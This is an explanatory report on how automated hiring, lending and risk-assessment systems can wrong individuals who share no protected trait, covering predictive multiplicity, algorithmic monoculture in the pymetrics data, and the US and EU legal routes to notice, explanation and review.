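# Redress for AI harms that fall on individuals rather than recognizable groups

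## Automated harm to people with no shared group

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, who gets a loan, or whose benefit claim a government office pays. When their mistakes fall mainly on women or on Black applicants, standard statistical tests can detect the pattern, and the people affected can often point to a law against it. Other mistakes fall on people with an unusual mix of traits, or on people whom a different and equally good version of the program would have accepted. These people may have no race, sex, age or other recognized characteristic in common, and they usually do not know of one another.

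Redress means correcting a wrong decision, compensating the person who suffered it, or changing the system that produced it. Whether people harmed in this scattered way can get redress depends partly on the law and partly on how the systems work.

### From features to a decision

A system of this kind starts from features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as years of experience or whether they hold a driving licence. A person's feature combination is their particular set of values for these features. A model, which is a formula that a developer has fitted to past cases, turns the combination into a score. In the simplest models, each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. In more complex ones, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a gap in employment may leave one applicant's score unchanged but greatly lower another's. The system then compares the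 score with a threshold, and only people above it go through.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example. Job applicants played 12 or 16 online games on a platform run by the firm pymetrics, which used data from their play to assess them. For each client's position, pymetrics trained a model to compare the play of at least 50 people already in that role with random profiles from its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and employers typically rejected those applicants without further review. The cut-off is partly a convention, since some clients wanted two grades of recommendation and others wanted five tiers. With a cut-off of 0.5, applicants scoring 0.49 and 0.51 receive opposite recommendations despite nearly identical scores, and moving the cut-off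 would only create the same problem at a different score.

Calling such a decision wrong requires a standard other than the score. The natural standard is whether the applicant could do the job in hiring, or whether the borrower would repay in lending. A system can err by rejecting a qualified person or accepting an unqualified one, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Wrongful rejections are the errors that matter for redress, but they are harder to count because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that the score was mistaken, whereas an employer eventually finds out about a bad hire.

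The score may also measure something that only resembles the standard. In the pymetrics case, the training data led the software to favor applicants who were similar to current staff. That similarity may or may not track ability to do the work, a question Bommasani and colleagues left aside. An applicant who would do the job well in an unfamiliar way could score badly even though the software worked as its makers intended.

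### How discrimination is usually measured

Most tests for discrimination do not examine individual errors at all. They compare selection rates, meaning the share of applicants who get through, between protected groups: people who share a characteristic named in equality law, such as race, sex, age or disability. The best-known yardstick is the American four-fifths rule. It comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, adopted with three other government bodies in 1978. Under the EEOC's guidelines (2024 edition), enforcement agencies generally take a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of "adverse impact". The calculation is a single division:

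impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and an employer selects 300 of the men (60%) and 225 of the women (45%). The impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If 20 men and 20 women apply and 12 men and 9 women succeed, the ratio is again 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. In their analysis, Bommasani and colleagues required both a ratio under 0.8 and a difference large enough that chance alone would produce it only about one time in twenty.

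The method is practical because it works without anyone knowing who was qualified. An employer needs only the decisions and a record of each applicant's group. This reliance on groups is also its limitation, because someone has to choose them before calculating the ratios. The guidelines specify the two sexes and a handful of racial and ethnic categories, but not age or disability, which other US statutes cover. A pattern that follows none of the specified categories does not change the ratios.

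The rule may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. They remain in effect until the agency completes that process, as the law firm Seyfarth explains in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). Even if the guidelines are withdrawn, comparing selection rates between known groups will probably remain the usual way to look for discrimination, since researchers and software vendors also rely on it.

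### Harms that a group comparison can miss

An automated system can harm people outside the listed groups for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what they would have to prove.

One reason is that a model fitted to do well across a whole population can still fail badly on a few people whose traits seldom occur together. The features its developer chose may leave out whatever matters in their case. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) calls this the "individual representation problem," in which no set of inputs chosen for a population can describe every member faithfully. The complaint here is about accuracy, because these people were qualified and the system was wrong about them far more often than about others.

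A decision can also depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate overall but decide the same person's case differently, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If the developer picks a model that rejects someone the others would have accepted, that person can object that no one could give a reason for the difference. The objection is stronger under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, because one arbitrary choice can lead many employers to reject the same applicant.

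*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), on automated decisions about complaints, argues that if a system grants money for one phrasing of a complaint and refuses it for another phrasing of the same facts, the complainant has lost the money whether or not the phrasing is linked to a protected group. Small average gaps between groups can hide much of this instability. The paper argues that group comparisons are still necessary because they detect real patterns, but that they shouldn't be the only test.

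The remaining harm can occur without any mistake. An algorithmic group consists of people whom a model treats alike because of shared patterns in their data, whether or not anyone would recognize them as a group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of people who must pay a €1,000 deposit because of an algorithm's prediction, although in race, sex and every other protected respect they are "completely normal and average". Even if the prediction is right about most of them, they may object that the criteria look irrelevant, that the practice deepens existing inequality, or that the prediction is false in their own case. Many non-discrimination statutes apply only to listed grounds such as ethnic origin, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, so the law offers these people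 little protection.

These harms can overlap. The model treats everyone with the same rare combination of traits alike, so they also form an algorithmic group. But a person who says the system is wrong about people like them needs evidence of errors, while objecting to anyone being sorted this way requires a fairness argument that holds even if the system is accurate.

### An example: 50 applicants among 100,000

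In a hypothetical case, a hiring tool screens 100,000 qualified applicants, so every rejection is wrong. Twelve yes/no features describe each applicant, such as whether the person has a professional licence, has spent more than a year out of work, or has had only one previous employer. Sex is not one of the features. Twelve such features allow 4,096 (2¹²) combinations. If applicants were spread evenly, about 24 would share each one. In practice traits cluster, so some combinations would describe thousands of people and others nobody.

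The tool wrongly rejects 10% of applicants in general. At one combination, which 50 people share, it wrongly rejects 80%.

| Applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the one combination | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 99,950 | 9,995 | 10% |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,035 | 10.035% |

The 40 people make up 0.4% of all wrongful rejections. If the tool had treated their combination like any other, it would have wrongly rejected 5 of the 50. The overall error rate would then have been 10% instead of 10.035%, a difference no one would notice by watching only that rate.

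If half of all applicants are women, half of the 50 are women, and the tool's errors otherwise fall evenly between the sexes, then women and men have the same error rate, 10.035%, and the same selection rate. The impact ratio is exactly 1, which correctly shows no disparity by sex.

The result hardly changes if all 50 are women. The tool would then wrongly reject 5,035 of 50,000 women and 5,000 of 50,000 men. Selection rates would be 89.93% and 90%, giving an impact ratio of 0.999, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. So the 50 go unnoticed partly because they share no protected characteristic and partly because they are few. The same arithmetic applies to each of the twelve features on its own. If half of all applicants have a professional licence, including the 50, the error rate for licence-holders is 10.07%.

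Yet the harm is large when these 50 people are compared with everyone else. Their selection rate is 20%, against 90% for the rest, an impact ratio of 0.22. The four-fifths calculation would flag this disparity, but no one has a reason to single out this combination from the other 4,095.

The example can also illustrate an arbitrary choice between models. Suppose the developer had a second tool that also made 10,035 wrongful rejections, but accepted nearly all of the 50 and wrongly rejected more people outside the 50. The two tools would be equally accurate overall, and the developer could pick either without knowing that the choice determined whether about 40 people were accepted or rejected.

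### What redress requires

To obtain redress, one of those 40 people must first learn that she was harmed. She may not learn from the rejection that software scored her application, or that she was qualified for the job.

She must then show that her rejection resulted from a fault in the system rather than bad luck. This is hard even if she can prove she was qualified, because 10,034 other qualified people were also rejected, nearly all of them through ordinary errors. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that individuals bear the harm while accepted notions of fairness apply to aggregates, so a person may be unable to tell whether her experience was a problem until she can compare it with those of others. Together, the 50 cases are overwhelming evidence of a fault, because 40 rejections would almost never occur by chance at an error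 rate of 10%. But the 50 people do not know of one another, and the employer or vendor holds the records. Nor does the pattern fully settle her own case. About 5 of the 40 would have been rejected at the ordinary error rate anyway, so the probability that the fault made the difference for her is roughly seven in eight.

She also needs a legal claim. A decision can be mistaken or arbitrary without being unlawful, and the fault in this example is unrelated to any characteristic that equality law protects. Some other rule would have to give her a right to an explanation, a review or damages.

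Last, she needs the time and money to pursue it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it. Recourse here means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision, while accepting the present one as correct. The worry seems at least as strong for redress, where a claimant must also prove something about a system that someone else controls. Hiring an expert to examine the tool would cost about as much for one rejected applicant as for all 40, and a single applicant may have lost only the chance of an interview.

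## How models come to fail particular individuals

A developer can tell from a model's overall error rate roughly how many people it will misclassify, but not which ones. Which people those are can depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to keep. When many employers buy from the same vendor, that choice can affect many of the same person's job applications.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

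A developer who trains a model makes many choices. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and sorted these choices by how much the developer knows about their effects. A developer makes an intentional choice to get a known result, such as using a simple model because people can understand it. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, such as keeping a popular program's default settings. An arbitrary choice has effects that the developer can discover only by training the model and examining it. Most real choices are a mixture of these types.

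The clearest arbitrary choice is the random seed. Many training methods use random numbers, for instance to set a model's starting values or the order in which it processes past cases, and the seed is the number that determines them. A developer who changes the seed from 1 to 2 and runs the same program on the same data may get a different model, with no reason to prefer either.

Luck also affects which past cases end up in the training data, and therefore how a model treats people with unusual circumstances. Suppose a lender has records of 20,000 past borrowers, six of whom were self-employed, new to the country and without a credit card. If four of the six defaulted, a flexible model may treat that combination as a bad risk. If the records had included three more such borrowers who repaid, the model might have treated it as ordinary. Those three records would barely change the model's overall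 accuracy or its predictions for salaried borrowers with long credit histories, which are based on thousands of similar cases.

Design choices can also cause a model to fail particular individuals. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes/no questions, and the developer sets how many questions it may use. Allowing one more question may lead the tree to split off and reject a small set of people whom the shorter tree would have accepted.

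Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes errors, another model can in principle make the same number of errors about different people. This disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, is a normal by-product of imperfect prediction, so a person whom one model gets wrong and another would get right can't simply accuse the developer of negligence. It can also defeat recourse, because advice on how to get a better decision from one model may fail once the developer replaces it.

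### Measuring the disagreement

To measure multiplicity, researchers first group the best model they can find with every other model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of it. They call this group a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

Two measures then describe how far the competing models disagree. The conflict ratio concerns one person. It is the share of models that decide her case differently from the majority:

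conflict ratio = number of models on the minority side ÷ number of models

A person's conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Ambiguity is the share of a set of people whose conflict ratio is above zero, meaning that at least one competing model would change their decision. Frohnapfel and colleagues also use a stricter version that counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds some threshold, so that a single differing model isn't enough for someone to be counted.

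In a small example, five models each screen the same ten qualified applicants. Each model wrongly rejects two of them, so all five are 80% accurate.

| Applicant | Rejected by | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | All five models | 0 |
| B | Models 1 and 2 | 0.4 |
| C | Model 3 | 0.2 |
| D | Model 4 | 0.2 |
| E | Model 5 | 0.2 |
| F to J | No model | 0 |

Four of the ten applicants, B to E, would get a different decision from some competing model, so the ambiguity is 40%. With a threshold of 0.3, only B counts, and the ambiguity drops to 10%.

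A person can have a low conflict ratio even when most models disagree with the decision she received. In the example, if the employer uses model 3, applicant C loses the job although four of the five models would have accepted her. Her conflict ratio is only 0.2 because it measures the share of models in the minority, which here is the employer's model alone. The share of models that disagree with the one used is more useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, and for C it is 80%.

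Applicant A is worse off than anyone, even though her conflict ratio is 0. Every model is wrong about her, perhaps because the recorded features leave out what makes her good at the job. Agreement among models is evidence that the choice between them did not matter, but much weaker evidence that the decision was right.

### A proposal to report conflict under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already gives providers, the companies that develop AI systems, a reason to calculate these figures. The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment and education, to cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" in their technical documentation and, "when appropriate", performance regarding specific persons in their instructions to users. Frohnapfel and colleagues say an overall accuracy figure can't meet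 a requirement about particular people. If equally good models disagree about someone's case, none of them can decide it reliably, and the conflict ratio measures this.

They propose that providers give deployers, the organisations that use the systems, a tool for checking the conflict ratio of each person they assess. Deployers would then send high-conflict cases to a human. Sending cases to a human goes beyond what the Act requires, as they acknowledge. Providing the tool rests on an interpretation of the Act, because the Act sets no criteria for choosing the "specific persons" and the technical standards for measuring accuracy were still unfinished when they wrote. An applicant would benefit if the deployer acted on her ratio, but she would not necessarily see it.

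Measuring conflict among competing models takes less computation than it might seem. For most kinds of model, nobody can list every competitor, so the researchers tested whether a modest number of alternatives was enough. In one experiment, they built artificial data in which half of the cases were true toss-ups. Training 10,000 models on a single sample, with varied settings and seeds, badly understated the conflict, but 200 models came close to the true level when each was trained on a different random resample of the data. On COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about reoffending by US defendants, 500 models gave an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a complete list of more than two million simple decision trees.

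By that measure, about half of the people in the COMPAS data would receive a different prediction from at least one competing model. Such figures depend heavily on how much less accurate than the best model a competitor is allowed to be. In one test, models used US survey data to predict whether someone had a job. The best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers counted any model within ten percentage points of it as a competitor. Few developers would consider a model with 68% accuracy equally good. A narrower margin would exclude such models and often reduce the measured disagreement.

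### Less disagreement than theory allows

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) used a much narrower margin in its study of RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether an inmate is likely to reoffend. Its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. With help from researchers at the Catalan justice department, Singh and Castillo worked out which of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 were followed by a return to prison within five years for a new crime. They then trained scoring models that add up whole-number points for 43 features, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 models that performed within about 1% of the best on the training data and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups.

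To judge whether these models disagreed a lot, the researchers needed to know how much disagreement was possible. If some number *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about her. Disagreement is greatest when the errors spread as evenly as possible over everyone, and it shrinks when the models make their errors about the same people. This gives a floor for the average agreement between two models:

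agreement ≥ 1 − [*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *d*(1 − *d*)] ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1) ÷ 2]

Here *μ* is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and *d* is the part of *μ* after the decimal point. In the example with five models, *μ* is 1 and *d* is 0, so agreement can't fall below 60%. Actual agreement is 82%, because all five models make one of their two errors about applicant A.

The gap was wider in the prison study. For 78 models that each err on about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the study's basic scoring models on the 2019 releases, the formula gives a floor of about 54% for agreement between two models. Singh and Castillo found that two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models gave similar results even though they assigned quite different points to the same features. They disagreed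 mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

These results are evidence against the view that choosing among good models usually makes everyone's prediction a matter of chance. The problem still isn't trivial. With ambiguity at about 30%, at least one of the 78 models would have changed the prediction for close to a third of the people released. The 91% figure for average agreement looks more reassuring because a person's case is ambiguous if even one model disagrees, but one model barely affects the average. Singh and Castillo also suggest why earlier work on COMPAS found more conflict. They required their own models to treat groups similarly and to lower a person's score for progress in rehabilitation, and each requirement rules out some competing models.

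Models that are each wrong about a third of people but rarely disagree must be wrong about many of the same people. Using a different model from the same set would not have helped those people.

When models disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of them produces. They compare this to a built-in appeal, because the inmate automatically gets the lower score that a successful objection would have won. On the 2019 releases, the policy wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the basic scoring models. But it missed 31.1% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. They defend this trade-off in decisions about punishment, where the law traditionally resolves doubt in favour of the accused. The policy would be harder to apply to hiring, since an employer with ten vacancies can't hire everyone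 that at least one model would accept.

### Whether a different score changes the decision

In many systems a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's score, and that person might ignore an arbitrary difference in scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. In one validation test, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks admitted applicants above the others.

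Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. Each score came from one of two models, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The design avoids the ethical problem of harming applicants by deliberately showing officers a worse score, because neither model was clearly worse.

The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. A little under half of those differences were a single step on the ten-point scale, but the average gap over all applicants was 1.49 steps. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. The standard error was 0.33 points, so an effect of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

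As Lee and colleagues say, the result rules out effects much above one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one point would be a quarter of their chance of admission. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

The experiment also cannot show why the effect was so small. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but discounted small differences. Either way, they were experienced staff who read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. An employer that rejects everyone below a threshold has no stage at which someone could disregard an arbitrary score. Human review can therefore protect applicants from predictive multiplicity only if their applications reach a human.

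### Why different models can fail the same person

Under multiplicity, an applicant rejected by one employer may still be accepted by another that uses a different model, but under algorithmic monoculture every employer may reject her. The employers may all use the same model, or they may use separate models that make similar mistakes because they share training data, measurements or methods.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically when several models trained on the same data will all fail the same person. It distinguishes errors caused by the random seed from errors caused by the training sample. If most seeds would produce a model that judges an applicant correctly, training each employer's model with a fresh seed makes it unlikely that all of them will wrongly reject her. If the sample contains nobody like her, new seeds help little,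 because every model lacks the same information.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small qualified group that makes up a share *p* of the population. The chance that a random sample of *n* people contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the earlier hiring example, the 50 people who shared one feature combination were 0.05% of 100,000 applicants. A training sample of 2,000 would miss such a group about 37% of the time, and a sample of 6,000 about 5%. When the sample misses them, all the models may reject them while remaining highly accurate overall. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this risk.

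This also limits what the conflict ratio can detect. The models may all agree about a person the sample missed, as they do about applicant A in the table, and all be wrong.

### The pymetrics study

The best evidence about monoculture in practice comes from pymetrics, which sells game-based hiring assessments. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research. The data cover 3,372,132 applicants and 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Positions drew about 2,400 applications each on average, too many for staff to read them all.

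Because each applicant had a single identifier, the researchers could follow the same person from one employer to another. Most people applied only once, but more than half a million applied several times. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were not recommended for any. This is systemic rejection, meaning that the person was rejected for every pymetrics-screened position she applied to.

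Some people would be unlucky every time even if employers decided independently. The researchers therefore compared these rates with a baseline of independence. For a person who applies to *k* positions, where *s*₁ is the share of applicants whom the first position recommends, *s*₂ the share for the second, and so on, the baseline is:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

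The study's baseline amounts to how often *k* different people, each applying to one of the positions, would all be rejected. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, this would happen about 3% of the time for four positions and 0.02% for ten. The study used each position's own rejection rate, so its baseline may differ from these figures. The observed rate was significantly higher than the baseline at every number of applications.

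Identical models explain little of the excess. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. Shared measurements are the more likely cause. Twelve of the games were the same for all positions, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for any further application within 330 days. An applicant who played badly one afternoon, or whose way of playing resembled that of few current employees, was therefore assessed on the same data at each new employer for most of a year.

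For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied was close to the rate expected if firms decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that rejection everywhere in excess of that expected rate may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

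That contrast is less decisive than it looks, because real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who each judged ability well would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so we should expect some excess over the baseline even without a monoculture. The fictitious résumés could hardly show this excess, because the economists had designed them to be equally appealing to employers apart from traits such as name, age and sex. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and say that they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. Their data show that rejections clustered on particular people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

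A simulation tested another possible explanation, that these people had applied for the wrong jobs. Since the models always give the same output for the same data, the researchers could calculate how applicants would have fared in jobs they never applied for. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. The least successful applicant still received recommendations from 52 of the models, about 11%.

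Nobody applies to 495 positions, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. For each person, they drew at random from jobs that shared applicants with the jobs she had actually sought, which covered about 145 models on average. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Passing this stage would only have put them in the pool that a recruiter might consider.

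### A pattern by race that the total concealed

The same records show how a disparity can disappear when the data are pooled, even for groups that are obvious ones to check. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also found no cause for concern.

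US guidelines, however, call for assessing each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced.

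The researchers explain the discrepancy with an extreme case. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, men and women could be recommended at equal rates overall even though the models discriminated for every position. Something similar happened here on a smaller scale, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The findings don't establish that any employer broke the law, because an employer can sometimes justify a selection method that has adverse impact.

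Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so the researchers probably undercounted. They also note that some systemic rejections will not correlate with any characteristic that discrimination agencies have authority to investigate.

### When exclusion becomes a wrong

Some of these repeated rejections may be arbitrary. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one, and that the moral problem begins when the same arbitrariness shuts a person out of many opportunities.

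Creel and Hellman first ask what people mean when they call a decision arbitrary. An algorithm follows rules and gives consistent results, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being unpredictable or ungoverned by rules. The most plausible meaning is that the method serves the decision-maker's own goals badly, as when a lender who wants profit uses a tool that is poor at finding reliable borrowers. A mistake about one borrower isn't enough to show this, since every method makes some mistakes. Even if the tool is poor overall, the rejected borrower is in effect claiming that the lender had a duty to pursue its own profit more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think lenders owe borrowers such a duty, just as a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't thereby wrong everyone else.

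If a thousand managers each have different quirks, an applicant rejected by one can succeed with another. If one algorithm replaces them all, its quirks can exclude the same person across a large part of a sector. Losing that much opportunity is a serious harm that calls for a justification, and an arbitrary criterion provides none, whereas a well-founded one provides at least a weak one. The harm can occur even when the algorithm passes every standard test of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman attribute the problem to the uniformity of the decisions, so they favour remedies that make the decisions less uniform, such as adding some randomness to the selection.

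Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture need not exclude more people from work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whatever algorithms the firms use. A shared ranking doesn't keep the runner-up out of work either, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, she is the highest-ranked candidate left for the next firm.

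In their example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last in two of them and so gets no job. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. Her risk is one in three either way, provided all rankings are equally likely.

This reply seems not to apply to screening by threshold, where each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. In that case, varied algorithms will give more people at least one acceptance than a shared algorithm will. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if acceptance means a job, the comparison rests on an unstated assumption that there are more jobs when algorithms vary. If acceptance means only that a human will read the application, they argue, it is often worth little to someone who is not hired. They also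 doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people out year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

They concede more to the worry about lost information. Firms that judge candidates separately can together notice good ones whom a single system would overlook, although an algorithm that combined all the firms' judgments could do as well or better. They are more persuaded by the worry that a shared system that always picks whoever looks best on present evidence may never try unfamiliar candidates, and so may never discover that it was wrong about them. In their simulations, systems that pooled all their information failed more often than separate systems to identify the better of two options. This problem seems especially likely to harm people with rare combinations of features.

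The pymetrics data partly support each side. They record recommendations, not hires, so they can't show that monoculture left more people out of work, and they don't refute Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs. The simulation is also evidence against the strongest fear, total exclusion, since each person in it would be accepted by at least one model.

However, a candidate whom some models would accept may not have a realistic chance of finding one. The least successful person in the simulation had no way to know which 52 of the 495 models would accept her. If she had chosen ten at random, all ten would have rejected her about one time in three. The assumption that algorithms keep up with changes in a candidate is also doubtful for a system that reuses the same game results for 330 days.

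A person seeking redress wants to know whether a fault deprived her of opportunities she should have had. The total number of people without jobs doesn't answer that, nor does the fact that someone else got the job. Monoculture can make an individual's loss larger. Ten unrelated errors might deprive ten people of one interview each, whereas one shared error can deprive a single person of all ten. Her claim is then more worth pursuing, if she can establish that an error occurred.

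Hedden and Raghavan note that monoculture has one advantage, which is that faults in a single algorithm should be easier to find and correct than faults that arise from many systems interacting. The pymetrics study supports this, since the researchers could link applications across 156 employers only because one vendor held all the records. An applicant rejected by ten employers cannot see those records, and may never learn that all ten rejections were based on the same set of game results.

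## What one person can learn and contest

In the hiring example, a tool wrongly rejected 40 of the 50 qualified people who shared one feature combination. Suppose one of the 40 gets a short rejection email. Her next steps depend on where she lives and whether the law treats job applicants like loan applicants.

### Notice in the United States

US law gives a job applicant the most help when the employer relied partly on an outside company's file on her. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. After the decision, the employer must name the company that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute errors in it. The company then generally has 30 days to investigate. This process works well for someone whose report lists a stranger's conviction, but it does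 little for the applicant in the example, because every recorded fact about her is correct. The Act's coverage is also less clear for a score that a hiring vendor calculates from her own answers than for a traditional background check.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires a lender that refuses an application to give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A typical reason is that her income is too low for the amount requested. Each reason usually covers only one feature, so the reasons are unlikely to reveal that a model handles a particular combination of features badly. Neither Act gives her a right to have a person reconsider the decision itself.

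No general federal rule requires an employer to disclose that software scored an application, although some states and cities have their own rules. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which the state approved in September 2025, go further than most, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A business must give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how it affected the person. It must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies.

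One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Another covers a hiring tool that an employer uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The tool in the example might well qualify, because it accepts 90% of qualified applicants and shows no disparity by sex. The applicant could then get an explanation but neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

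### Explanation and review in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her more rights. Article 15 lets her obtain the data an organisation holds about her and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation permits such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

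The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, since a company could say that its staff made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a vendor's hiring score could count as an automated decision if employers nearly always reject applicants who score below a threshold.

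In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a complex formula would not. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

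Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request and can extend this by two more, by which time an employer may have filled the job. The regulation allows compensation for breaches of its own rules, but a mistaken judgment about an applicant is not necessarily a breach.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The person asks the deployer, here the employer. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human made the final decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the right covers every use listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure (point 2). Article 86 doesn't include a right to have the decision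 reversed.

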